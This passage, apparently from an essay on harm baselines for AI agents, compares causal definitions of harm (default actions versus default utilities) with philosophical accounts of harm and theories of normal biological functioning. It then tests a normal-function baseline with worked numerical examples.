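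The preference may still sacrifice little benefit in practice. Richens and colleagues applied the method to a published model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Compared with the dose that had the greatest average effect, a somewhat lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the average effect by only 2 per cent.

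Simply making the agent cautious would not have the same effect. In another of their examples, Alice has put $80 into an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a certain $10. An assistant that avoids variance never makes the trade, however heavily it weighs variance. It either rescales the investment or cancels it, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. If its harm aversion, λ, is below about 12, it scales the investment up twentyfold, and above that it makes the trade.

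The method needs more information than a clinical trial can provide. The figure of 10 patients depends on the allergy being unrelated to robustness. If every allergic patient were robust, treatment 2 would harm 20 in 100, and if none were, it would harm nobody. A trial can't distinguish these three cases, because the survival rates are the same in each and nobody can observe one patient both treated and untreated. The agent therefore needs a causal model of the disease as well as records of who recovered.

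The default action also explains why Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Batman has no obligation to give Robin anything, so keeping the clubs is the default action and cannot be worse than the default. If Batman were a shop clerk and Robin had already paid, the default would be to hand the clubs over, so keeping them would be harmful.

In cases of preemption, the user has to choose which causal paths to count as well as the default. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Richens and colleagues leave out the path that runs through the theft's effect on Eve, and find that Alice harmed Bob. But they also describe two cases with the same causal structure and opposite intuitive answers about harm. In one, a thief takes a dollar from Bob, which prevents a better thief from taking two. In the other, someone shoots a captive dead to spare him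 from being tortured to death. They count only the direct path for the thief but every path for the shooter, and nothing in the causal model determines which to use.

### Harm as an outcome below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility* instead, which is a level of well-being, not an action. Their definition starts from a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. One variable is the outcome, and each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. An act harms a person if it meets the first two of these conditions, and strictly harms them if it also meets the third:

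1. **H1.** The person's utility is below the default.
2. **H2.** There is an alternative such that doing this act *rather than* the alternative caused this outcome *rather than* a better one.
3. **H3.** If the agent had taken that alternative, the person would have ended up at least as well off as they actually are.

H2 and H3 can compare the actual outcome with different alternatives because of how Beckers and colleagues define causation. To test whether the heart attack caused Batman's death, one removes the heart attack but may hold other facts as they actually were. One such fact is that the cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead. With that fact held fixed, Batman survives without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, H1 holds too. H3 depends on what would have happened without the heart attack, with nothing held fixed.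 Batman would have died of the cannonball, which is no worse than dying of a heart attack, so the heart attack also strictly harmed him.

H1 separates failures to benefit from harms. Robin's default is to have no new clubs, so not getting them leaves him no worse off than his default. But if he had been a professional golfer's caddy for years and had received a set every season, the default would plausibly include the clubs. Beckers and colleagues give a similar example of a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default is the utility of being tipped, so the customer harms the waiter. The same behaviour harms no one in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The causal models and the utilities can be identical in the two countries, so the verdicts differ only because the defaults do.

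Their self-driving car example uses all three conditions. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway and is on course to hit it in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the fence injures him and 0 if the collision does, and let the default be 1.

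H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 also holds, because if we remove the steering but hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary vehicle, Bob is unhurt. H3 fails because without the steering he would actually have hit the vehicle and ended up at 0. So the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If we add the alert as a third option and suppose he is right, he would have ended up at 1 under that option, so H3 holds and the car strictly harmed him.

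The finding of harm in this example depends on the default of 1. If the designer had used the utility of doing nothing as the default, it would be 0, H1 would fail, and steering into the fence would not be a harm, even with a safer option available.

H1 supplies the standard and H2 attributes the outcome to the act, so separate conditions serve the two functions of a baseline. The default could therefore be a level of health, or another standard that contains no information about who did what. H2 also keeps an act from counting as harmful merely because nobody could have reached the standard. If a disease has no permanent cure, a successful operation may leave the patient below good health, but it causes no harm, because no alternative would have been better.

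But H2 can attribute too much. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier. H2 therefore implies that the officer's inaction caused the death, even though the soldier would have died either way. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case and consider it an unsolved problem about causation in general. It would be a practical problem for an AI agent, since a penalty on harm would count deaths the agent could not have prevented.

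### How much harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts. If an act led to outcome o, and doing the act rather than some alternative caused o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here u is the person's utility and d is the default. The harm of the act is the largest value the formula gives for any alternative. The formula measures the shortfall from the default or from the better outcome, whichever is lower, so nobody counts as harmed by lacking something that was never possible.

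Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default utility is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and can't get more, tipping $5 does no harm, while tipping $1 does 0.04 of harm (0.05 − 0.01). If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm. An agent that maximized the waiter's utility would tip all $30, but one that minimized harm could tip only $20.

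*Quantifying Harm* also scores the two treatments again, taking being cured as the default and comparing each option with all the others. Of every 100 patients, treatment 2 now harms all 20 that it kills, including those who would have died anyway, for the same reason that the heart attack harmed Batman. Treatment 1 harms 16, because 16 of the 20 who die after it would have lived with treatment 2. By the same reasoning, leaving everyone untreated would harm 46, because 46 of the 50 who die would have lived with one treatment or the other.

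| Patients harmed per 100 | Default action: no treatment | Default utility: being cured |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 20 |

Beckers and colleagues object to the first column because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so doing nothing would be better than treatment 2. That is true for an agent that only minimizes harm, but the agent Richens and colleagues propose also counts survival, and it chooses treatment 2 over no treatment unless λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues object to the second column because treatment 1 makes no patient worse off than leaving them alone would, and doctors would normally call it less effective than treatment 2 for some patients, not harmful. Both columns seem defensible. The first shows what a treatment does to people who would otherwise have been left alone, and the second shows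 what patients lose when a doctor picks one option over a better one.

### Two defaults and no rule for choosing them

Beckers and colleagues' main objection to default actions is a case in which a doctor prescribes a drug and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original complaint. The doctor clearly harmed the patient. But prescribing the drug was standard, so it is the obvious default action, and comparing the doctor's action with itself shows no harm. A default utility avoids this problem because it need not be the utility of any particular action. If the default is the patient's health before the reaction, the reaction leaves the patient below it.

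Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a point of comparison and need not be the proper thing to do. To find out what the drug did to the patient, they would compare it with no drug, and that comparison shows the harm. This reply deals with the example, but it lets the user pick whichever default gives the expected verdict. In the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) ask what makes an action a legitimate default and find no systematic answer in the paper by Richens and colleagues.

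Beckers and colleagues' own proposal faces the same question. They "do not give a general recipe" for choosing the default utility, since many factors go into a good default and reasonable people can disagree about it. They regard this flexibility as an advantage. For instance, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may have different defaults in mind. Richens and colleagues also say that they have no general method for finding the default action.

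An example in *Quantifying Harm* shows how much the choice of default can matter in medicine. A patient can take a drug that keeps them stable at a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that cures them completely but kills them with probability p. If p is 0.1 and the default is normal health, with a utility of 1, the drug leaves a shortfall of 0.5 and the operation an average shortfall of 0.1, so the operation does less harm. (Capping the shortfall at what the other option would have achieved changes these figures to 0.45 and 0.05, but the operation still does less harm.) If the patient has taken the drug for years and is used to it, however, 0.5 seems a reasonable default. The drug then does no harm and the operation does an average harm of 0.05, so an agent that minimizes harm will leave the patient uncured. Normal health and the state the patient is used to both seem like natural defaults,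 and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

A fixed default utility can also miss a harm that someone else has repaired. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals money from Bob's account and Eve replaces it. Bob ends up with what he had at the start, so H1 fails and the theft does not count as harming him. A higher default would make the theft count as harm, but its level would have to depend on how much Alice stole. Beckers and colleagues accept the result. They treat harm as a morally neutral notion that applies equally to forest fires, so Alice can be a thief without having harmed Bob. A designer might find the result less acceptable, since an agent penalized for harm would have no reason to avoid damage that it expected someone else to repair.

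The later paper also allows the default to be a range. A guest at a child's birthday party might be expected to bring a present costing between $15 and $20. A cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits the child, and one within the range does neither. This fits the way people talk about presents, and possibly about health, but it requires choosing two numbers instead of one.

### Doing nothing to someone

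Immerman tries to derive the right comparison from general requirements. A good baseline should hold outside factors, such as the patient's disease, constant. It should also be neutral, which the counterfactual comparative account does not guarantee. In Alastair Norcross's example, the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher, Phil. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. Phil would have been worse off if Knight had not choked him, so the account implies that the choking did no harm.

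One could make the comparison neutral by asking how Phil would have fared if Knight had done what morality requires and no more. Immerman rejects this because people are sometimes obliged to do harm. A parent who throws a rock at a dog about to attack a toddler does the right thing but still harms the dog. Immerman therefore defines neutrality without moral terms. An act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. By this definition, Knight harmed Phil and the parent harmed the dog.

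This is in effect an inaction baseline for persons, and it has some of the same weaknesses. "Doing nothing" is again hard to define. Anyone who breathes in a shared room leaves slightly less oxygen for the others, so Immerman suggests that "doing nothing" to someone might mean doing virtually nothing to them, or neither harming nor benefiting them. The first version needs a threshold, and the second uses the concept of harm to define harm. The problem with Bob's car also remains. If the car had done nothing, Bob would have hit the stationary vehicle, so no lesser injury counts as harm, even if the car could have avoided injuring him altogether.

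Neglect is not a harm on this account either. Immerman accepts this and says that someone who ignores a niece while she drowns does something terrible but does not harm her. That may be how people use the word "harm", but a penalty on harm in this sense would not discourage a care robot from abandoning its patient, so the designer would need to penalize neglect separately.

Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, found a different problem, which arises when someone does two things at once. Suppose Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. The kick takes 10 points from Brian's well-being and the song adds 4. Brian is 6 points worse off than if Alexander had done nothing to him, so the account implies that the song harmed him. If the kick had taken 4 points and the song had added 10, the account would imply that the kick was harmless.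 The counterfactual comparative account gets both cases right, provided that Alexander would have done each act even without the other.

Johansson and Risberg consider several repairs. One is to compare the song with a world in which Alexander neither sings nor does anything else in its place. This fails if Alexander only wants to show off his multitasking, because without the song he would not have kicked either. Another is to ask what the song would have done on its own. But if someone injects two chemicals that give great pleasure together and great pain separately, each injection would count as harmful even though the recipient feels only pleasure.

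Another option is to apply the comparison only to everything Alexander did to Brian, taken together. Johansson and Risberg find this disappointing, since the debate is about which acts harm people. It may disappoint a designer less. Comparing a patient's condition after a robot's shift with what it would have been if the robot had stood idle is a reasonable way to choose between two robots. But the comparison helps little in finding which of the robot's actions to change, and it would let unrelated benefits offset injuries.

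The account also does not fully solve preemption. In an earlier example from Johansson and Risberg, Phil asks Knight the way to the library and Knight chokes him. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have gone into the wrong building and met Knight's equally aggressive brother, who would have choked him instead. On Immerman's account, Knight did not harm Phil. Johansson and Risberg now concede that one could defend this verdict, because Phil was already heading for the brother. The same reasoning would apply to Batman, who was already in the path of the cannonball, but the verdict seems harder to accept in his case.

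### Harm relative to an alternative

Norcross draws a more radical conclusion from such cases in *Morality by Degrees* (2020). He holds that there is no basic fact about whether an act harmed someone, only facts about whether it left them better or worse off than particular alternatives would have. Eggleston sets out the argument, which considers three readings of the phrase "if the act had not been performed".

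The default for measuring harm could be what would have happened if the agent had stayed still, or if the agent had never been there. Norcross argues against both readings by imagining someone who comes across a cruel experiment with a hundred buttons. If nobody presses a button within thirty seconds, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 reduces the agony very slightly, and each lower-numbered button reduces it more, down to button 0, which prevents it entirely. The newcomer presses 99. The victim is slightly better off than if the newcomer had stood still or stayed away, so on both readings the newcomer benefited the victim. Norcross finds this absurd, because the newcomer could have pressed 0.

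The third reading compares the act with whatever the agent would most likely have done instead. Knight's case is the counterexample. It shows that, on this reading, the more vicious people are, the more their lesser cruelties count as benefits, because they would otherwise have done something worse. Eggleston agrees that this reading fails.

Norcross still allows people to talk about harm, but holds that the alternative they use for comparison depends on the conversation. Suppose a man's father leaves him half of an estate, and he would have inherited all of it without a will. People discussing his plans to invest the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him, but if they are discussing how badly he treated his father and how little he deserves, they can truly say that it benefited him.

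Eggleston finds this strange, because someone could truly say on Monday that an act was a harm and on Tuesday, having learned nothing new about the act, truly say, "What I said yesterday was true, but the act was not a harm." He grants that a considerate speaker would mention the change of context. He also defends the standard account by rejecting Norcross's verdict on the buttons. This defence seems promising, since the victim did suffer slightly less because of the newcomer, and one can condemn the newcomer for not pressing 0 without calling the press of 99 a harm. But the defence relies on comparing the act with inaction, so it implies that the self-driving car would not harm Bob by choosing the fence over a safe swerve.

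Norcross's view is close to the approach of Richens and colleagues, who ask the user to name a default action with each question. People in a conversation can state their comparison and change it. But an agent penalised for harm needs a comparison before it acts, and the people affected may not agree on one. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors, but sometimes misses a tumour that a surgeon could have removed. When a patient dies after such a miss, the family compares the outcome with what a human doctor would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy.

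## What species-typical functioning means

Normal health was one of the two natural defaults for the patient choosing between a drug and an operation. To use it, a designer would need a definition of normal health that does not depend on the user's judgement in each case. *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) provides one by defining health as normal functioning, where "normal" is a statistical term and "functioning" a biological one. Philosophers call this the biostatistical theory. Boorse meant it to explain what physicians mean by health and disease, not to set a standard for judging outcomes. The heart of Anna, the forty-year-old with the leaking valve, can illustrate each of the theory's terms.

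### From goals to pathology

An organism has a *goal*, in Boorse's sense, if it tends to adjust its behaviour to changing surroundings so that it keeps producing the same result. Goals form a hierarchy. Cells make compounds that muscles need, muscles move the body, and the movements help the animal eat and mate. Boorse puts the individual's survival and reproduction at the top. He concedes that biologists have some choice about the top goals, because most behaviour also helps preserve the species, its genes and the ecological balance. He chooses individual survival and reproduction because the writers of physiology textbooks seem to assume them.

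The *function* of a part is its contribution to these goals. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps to keep people alive, so pumping is its function. The contribution must also be standard in the population. If a squirrel's tail gets caught in a crack and this stops the squirrel from running under a car, protection from cars does not become a function of squirrels' tails.

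The *reference class* is the population that sets the standard, which Boorse defines as "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". In practice it is an age group of one sex of a species, so Anna's class is women of about forty. Boorse divides people by age and sex because bodies work differently at different ages and in each sex. For example, a child's skeleton is still growing, unlike an adult's. Blood groups don't need separate classes, since a textbook can list A, B, AB and O as the typical kinds. The textbook's composite description of a class is called the species design, and perhaps no individual fits it in every detail. Critics dispute the choice of classes, and all the later steps depend on that choice.

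*Normal functioning* means that each part performs all its typical functions with at least typical efficiency. Health also requires each part to be ready to do so when members of the class typically need it. Anna's heart must be able to cope with a flight of stairs even if she never climbs one. People with haemophilia are not healthy even if they are never injured, because their blood could not clot a wound.

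*Efficiency* is how well a part serves the goals, not how much it produces. The thyroid gland's function is to release as much hormone as the body currently needs, so a gland that releases too much or too little is inefficient.

A *pathology* is an internal state that reduces at least one functional ability below typical efficiency. If e is the efficiency with which a part can perform a function, and L is the lower limit of typical efficiency for that function in the reference class, then:

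the part is pathological if e < L

Boorse says that L, like any cut-off on a continuous scale, is a matter of convention, but that most diseases fall so far below it that its exact position hardly matters. Anna's heart is pathological if the leak brings e below L.

In 1977 Boorse used "disease" for all such states, including broken bones, gunshot wounds and drowning, which a standard medical nomenclature also listed. He points out that if injuries were not diseases, a person could be perfectly healthy and dead. He later switched to the term "pathological condition". The broad usage suits a theory of harm because much of the physical damage a machine could do to a person is injury. Boorse also added, more tentatively, a clause that counts limitations caused by the environment as diseases even when everybody has them.

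### Values, illness and excellence

Boorse holds that these definitions involve no value judgements. Whether pumping keeps people alive, how well a heart pumps and how well other hearts pump are matters of fact. He supports this by showing that medicine's list of diseases does not match what people find undesirable. Being short may reduce someone's quality of life more than a minor allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. Cowpox is a disease, even though catching it could save a person's life during a smallpox epidemic. Haemophilia is a disease because human blood typically clots, but the inability to regrow a severed limb is not, because human limbs typically do not grow back.

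These examples are good evidence that medicine does not identify diseases simply by asking whether each condition is bad. But values might still influence the earlier choice of survival and reproduction as the goals. Boorse replies that, whatever the goals, what contributes to them is an empirical question. This seems right, because two people with very different values could apply the definition to Anna's heart and get the same answer, provided they also agreed on the reference class and the cut-off. They might still disagree about whether these goals matter, since a body can serve survival and reproduction well while its owner is in pain or wants no children. Boorse also concedes in a footnote that how much abnormality counts as disease might vary between functions for reasons of value. If so, he says, health may depend on values in a minimal way.

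Values have a larger role in Boorse's concept of *illness*. An illness is a disease serious enough to be somewhat incapacitating, which gives others reasons to treat the patient or excuse them from duties. Someone with athlete's foot, warts and colour blindness has three diseases but is not ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes naturalism as the view that a disease is a malfunction that reduces well-being, but Boorse's definition does not require a disease to reduce well-being.

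*Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (Boorse, 2024) defends this separation against Jerome Wakefield, who holds that a disorder must also be harmful. Many diseases cause no symptoms for most of their course. Pathologists find some emphysema, a form of lung damage, in as many as half of all people, but only 18 in 1,000 adults in a survey had ever been told by a doctor that they had it. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys more than 90 per cent of the cells that make insulin before the classic symptoms appear, but Boorse counts the process as a disease from the attack on the first cell.

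Boorse also counts a donor's missing kidney as a disorder. Wakefield cites studies in which donating a kidney had no effect on life expectancy or overall kidney function, but Boorse replies that a disease need not affect either. In his view, "all surgery produces pathology, if only a tiny scar". A surgical robot would therefore cause pathology with every incision, even when the operation left the patient much better off.

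On Boorse's theory, functioning above the typical level is never pathological. He requires efficiency "within or above" the typical range, so a long-distance runner's unusually powerful heart is healthy. An overactive thyroid is pathological because producing too much hormone makes it less efficient.

Boorse thinks that calling the runner healthier than other people would bring in values. The typical range sets a minimum for health but no maximum, because treatment below it always aims to restore typical function, while the possible improvements above it conflict. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter their body allows, and biology does not determine which is worth becoming.

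### Functions that natural selection preserved

Other naturalists hold a selected-effect account, which defines a part's function by its history, as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The heart's function is to pump blood because ancestors whose hearts did so left more descendants, which is why people have hearts today. Griffiths and Matthewson, in *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, defend the version that considers only the recent selection that has kept a trait in the population, not how the trait first arose. This partly answers the objection that nobody can know the evolutionary past, because people whose hearts did not pump would clearly have left fewer descendants, recently as well as long ago.

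On this account, Anna's heart functions normally if it can do the things her recent ancestors' hearts did that helped preserve hearts of this kind. How well other women's hearts work today is irrelevant, so if every heart began to fail tomorrow, they would all be dysfunctional.

A heart has many selected effects, including circulating blood and supplying oxygen to the brain. An arterial clot can stop both even when nothing is wrong with the heart. *A Domino Theory of Disease* (Fagerberg, 2024) therefore follows the philosopher Karen Neander in counting a part as dysfunctional only if it cannot perform its most *proximal* function, which is roughly what the part does on its own. The heart's most proximal function is pumping. In Anna's case, the dysfunctional part is more specifically a valve, because its own function is to stop blood from flowing back and it fails to do so.

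Many healthy people's valves leak very slightly, so it is harder to say how much leakage is too much. The philosopher Peter Schwartz raised the same difficulty about the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out. Natural selection might favour a given ejection fraction in a population where most hearts pump poorly and eliminate it in one where most pump very well, so it is unclear which values selection has favoured.

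Griffiths and Matthewson reply that evolutionary biologists routinely handle such cases. Bodies have limited resources, so selection favours the best division of them among all the organs, not the strongest possible heart, and the best division changes with age and circumstances. Griffiths and Matthewson also accept that some boundaries in nature are vague. Their reply explains well why there may be no sharp line, but it doesn't give even a rough one for Anna's valve. Boorse at least tells us to look for one in the distribution of efficiency among women of her age.

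The two theories disagree most clearly about age-related changes. Griffiths and Matthewson consider an East Asian population in which nearly all two-year-olds can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but most twenty-year-olds cannot. Almost all eighty-year-olds have osteoarthritis, which makes joints stiff and painful. Lactose intolerance and osteoarthritis are typical of these age groups, so neither was a disease under Boorse's original definition.

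On the selected-effect account, lactose intolerance and osteoarthritis differ. Mammals stop making the enzyme that digests lactose after weaning because continuing would waste resources, so stopping is normal in this population. In northern Europeans it is a dysfunction, because selection favoured adults who could drink milk. Osteoarthritis is a dysfunction in everyone, because selection never favoured stiff joints for their usefulness in old age. They are a by-product of other things, such as genes that helped people when they were younger.

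The selected-effect account seems to give the better answer about osteoarthritis, but Boorse has a case that favors his own account. In this case, all the organs of the chest and abdomen are on the opposite side from usual, and the heart, on the right, pumps normally. If this arrangement does not affect survival or reproduction, Boorse sees no dysfunction. But if it was once a disadvantage and selection acted against it, a selected-effect account could imply that something is wrong with a body that works well. Considering only recent selection makes such cases rarer but does not rule them out.

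### Dysfunctions that spread

Fagerberg accepts selected-effect functions but argues that not every dysfunction is a disease. A disease must also cause trouble for other parts, as one falling domino knocks over the next. This can happen in several ways:

- One part may deprive another of something it needs. If a heart beats too slowly, the brain runs short of oxygen and the person faints.
- A part may send another the wrong signal. An overactive vagus nerve, which helps to regulate the heartbeat, can slow the heart too much. The heart is responding as it should, so the dysfunction is in the nerve.
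- The disturbance may eventually damage the second part, or the failure of one part may stop a larger system from working.

On this theory, Anna has a disease if her leaking valve deprives other organs of oxygen or strains the rest of her heart. If her body compensated fully for the leak, she would presumably have only what Fagerberg calls a trivial dysfunction. Fagerberg illustrates compensation with a boy whose epilepsy surgery removed his right occipital lobe and part of the temporal lobe, brain areas involved in recognizing faces. A few years later, other areas had taken over and he recognized faces normally.

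Fagerberg also classes a single dead cell, one failed kidney and voluntary sterilization as trivial, because the rest of the body goes on working. Boorse counts these as pathological. Fagerberg's answers are closer to what most people would call disease, but the same reasoning would seem to make involuntary infertility trivial, since the rest of the body does not depend on fertility. Fagerberg suggests treating it as a borderline case. That may be acceptable in a theory of disease, but a machine that made someone infertile against their will would have harmed them seriously. The theory also allows a trivial dysfunction to have a few effects on other parts, but does not settle how many it can have before it stops being trivial.

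Fagerberg assumes that disease is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature and not just in people's classifications. *The Disunity of Disease* (Maung, 2025) proposes an alternative. Hundertmark (2026) describes Fagerberg's and Boorse's theories as purely biological, one of two extremes that philosophers try to avoid by tying health to a person's abilities.

### Efficiency before statistics

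Before anyone can find the typical efficiency of a heart, they must be able to tell which of two hearts works better. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, argues that these comparisons are the core of Boorse's theory and that statistics have only a supporting role. Let C and C′ be two sets of capacities that a part might have, S the system it belongs to and G one of that system's goals. Then:

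C is more efficient than C′ if P(S achieves G | C) > P(S achieves G | C′)

The comparison assumes that the other, independent parts are working adequately and that the part being compared matters in the environment. Complete darkness, for example, would be an unsuitable environment for testing eyes.

For Anna, S could be her circulation and G the supply of oxygen to her tissues. A sound valve would make an adequate supply more likely, so her heart is less efficient than it would be with one. We can conclude this from how circulation works, without surveying other women. Efficiency is also not the same as any one measurement. For example, if Anna's leak is in the mitral valve, her ejection fraction may look normal because it includes the blood that her heart pumps backwards.

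Statistics are relevant only when someone wants to classify the heart as healthy or pathological. Hausman uses the median heart in the reference class as a guide to what is adequate and asks how much worse Anna's is. A different rule would classify a fixed share of hearts, say the weakest 1 per cent, as pathological. Schwartz had objected that the weakest 1 per cent of young men's hearts might still supply all the blood their bodies need, and that heart failure would not be healthy even if it became common.

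Hausman thinks Boorse never intended the fixed-share rule. Boorse's 1977 text gives some support to both readings. It defines normal efficiency by a "central region" of the distribution, which suggests a share, but a few lines later it describes abnormal efficiency as falling a certain distance below the mean.

Hausman differs from Boorse in two ways. If the best possible functioning is readily attainable, as with teeth that have no decay, Hausman takes it to define health even if few people have it. He also counts a level of functioning as pathological, however common, if it seriously threatens the body's goals, as paralysis does, and better levels are not extremely rare. He compares functioning with the median only in the remaining cases. If valves that close properly were readily attainable, Anna's leak could therefore count as pathological even if most women her age had one.

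For many purposes, Hausman doubts that anyone needs to draw a line between normal and pathological functioning. If George's hip lets him walk only a couple of blocks before the pain becomes overwhelming, and Peter's lets him walk for miles but not jog, Peter's hip is healthier, whether or not either hip is pathological. Such graded comparisons would help measure how much harm someone has suffered, which a yes-or-no test for disease cannot do.

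The comparisons are less clear when a part serves several goals. The amount of thyroid hormone that is best for building proteins may not be best for using energy. Colour blindness and short sight impair vision in different ways, and no single scale ranks them. Hausman admits that judgements about well-being are bound to play some role in deciding which comparisons to prioritise, although their importance as evidence declines as physiologists learn more. So even when each comparison is factual, a designer who needs one number for a whole person would have to weigh the comparisons against each other, and that weighing could depend on values.

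### Four senses of "normal"

These theories use "normal" for at least three properties. A condition can be *common* in the reference class, *efficient* in serving the body's goals, or *selected for* in recent evolution. In ordinary conversation, the word can also suggest that the condition is *good*.

Boorse (2022), in *The Meaning of Clinical Normality*, argues that "normal" never means good. Outside technical uses, he argues, it always means typical, at least typical or at most typical, and any approval comes from the context. "Temperatures have been abnormally high" is bad news in Miami in August and good news in northern Minnesota in January, but it means the same in both places. When a doctor tells parents that their child will have normal intelligence, the parents are relieved because they already value intelligence.

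Bear and Knobe's experiments are evidence that the word "normal" is not purely factual in ordinary usage, since people's idea of a normal amount of television shifted towards the ideal. Boorse could be wrong about ordinary usage and still be right that medicine has a factual sense of the word. Like Boorse, Wachbroit separates biological normality from values in *Normality as a Biological Concept*, but he also separates it from statistics.

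Even in medicine, it is easy to confuse what is common with what works efficiently. The "normal range" on a laboratory report usually covers the middle 95 per cent of results from apparently healthy people, so about one in twenty of them falls outside it by definition. Boorse points out that a result outside the range does not imply pathology, partly because the measurement may be only indirectly related to how well an organ works. A designer who used such ranges as a baseline would measure how unusual a patient's blood was rather than how well the patient's organs worked.

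The four senses come apart in the following cases:

| | Common | Efficient | Selected for | Good for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long-distance runner's heart | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Stiff, painful joints at eighty | yes | no | no | no |
| All organs reversed, with the heart on the right | no | yes | perhaps not | makes no difference |
| Cowpox during a smallpox epidemic | no | no | no | yes |
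| Fertility in someone who wants no children | yes | yes | yes | no |

Boorse's medical sense combines the first two columns, because a part is normal if it works at least as efficiently as is common in its reference class. The runner's heart qualifies, and so do the eighty-year-old's joints on the original definition. The last column doesn't affect the result, so sterilizing someone causes the same pathology whether or not they asked for it.

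## Building a harm baseline from normal functioning

The normal-function baseline has two versions. The first uses the definition of harm from Beckers and colleagues, which takes the default utility as an input. A designer could set that input at the lower limit of normal functioning and leave the rest of the definition unchanged. The second, simpler version drops the definition's causal conditions and penalizes the agent whenever anyone functions below normal. Both are meant to test the idea, and neither is a published proposal for AI agents.

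The idea has a precursor in ethics. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) proposed measuring harm from "the normal healthy state of an organism of the species in question". The baseline was needed for cases where the counterfactual comparative account has nothing to compare with. Suppose a government relaxes its rules for storing radioactive waste, and the waste later gives people cancer. The new rules also change where people work and whom they meet, so the victims would never have existed under the old ones. They are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet the policy seems to harm them. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. If the comparison is with a healthy human life of normal length, the policy does harm the victims. Harman left the boundaries of "healthy" vague because cancer and early death are clear cases, but a penalty has to be calculated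 as a number, so it needs a more precise baseline.

### Two versions and four people

Suppose a test of lung function has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 among healthy people in the reference class. If the scores follow a bell curve, 5 per cent of these people score below about 84, and that fifth percentile can serve as the lower limit of normal, L. Let f be a person's score after the agent has acted, and f* the score they would have had if the agent had left them alone. The two versions, and the plain counterfactual loss for comparison, are then:

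shortfall version (version one) = max(0, L − f)

causal version (version two) = max(0, min(L, f*) − f)

plain counterfactual loss = max(0, f* − f)

The causal version is the formula from *Quantifying Harm* with L as the default. In cases of preemption, f* would have to come from the causal test instead, but this isn't necessary for any of the four people below.

| | Shortfall version | Causal version | Plain counterfactual loss |
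|---|---|---|---|
| Agent lowers someone from 120 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Agent lowers someone from 90 to 80 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Someone is at 60, untouched by the agent | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent lowers someone from 60 to 55 | 29 | 5 | 5 |

Under the shortfall version, the agent loses 24 points for a patient it has never touched, because the formula contains no information about what damaged the patient's lungs. It even loses points for healthy people who score below the limit. In a group of 1,000, it would lose a little over 200 points for them.

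A penalty that the agent can't change doesn't affect its choices, but the agent can often change this one. Raising the patient from 60 to 84 removes a 24-point penalty whether or not the patient wants treatment. Suppose a treatment brings 80 per cent of such patients up to 84 and kills the rest, and count death as a score of 0. The expected penalty is 16.8 with the treatment (0.2 × 84) and 24 without it, so an agent that minimizes the penalty will treat the patient without being asked. This is the same kind of interference as in the example of the diner's sushi. If the penalty covers only the people on the agent's ward, the agent can also remove the 24 points by discharging the patient.

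Under the causal version, leaving this patient alone carries no penalty, while treatment has an expected penalty of 12 (0.2 × 60), so the agent does not treat. The causal version also doesn't penalize the agent for the 24 points that the person in the last row had lost before the agent made things worse.

These results depend on comparing the agent's act only with leaving the person alone. Beckers and colleagues compare it with every alternative open to the agent. If the agent could safely raise the patient from 60 to 75, their formula would give a harm of 15 for not doing so, and the agent would again have an incentive to treat people uninvited. Richens and colleagues considered a similar change to their own definition, taking the largest harm over all possible default actions, and found the results undesirable in every example they explored. Restricting the comparison to inaction avoids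 the problem, but then a care robot can neglect the patient at 60 without penalty, as on Immerman's account.

With that restriction, the causal version is the plain counterfactual loss on a scale where every score above 84 counts as 84. For example, lowering someone from 90 to 80 counts as lowering them from 84 to 80. The comparison with inaction therefore provides all the attribution, and normal functioning only determines which losses are exempt from the penalty.

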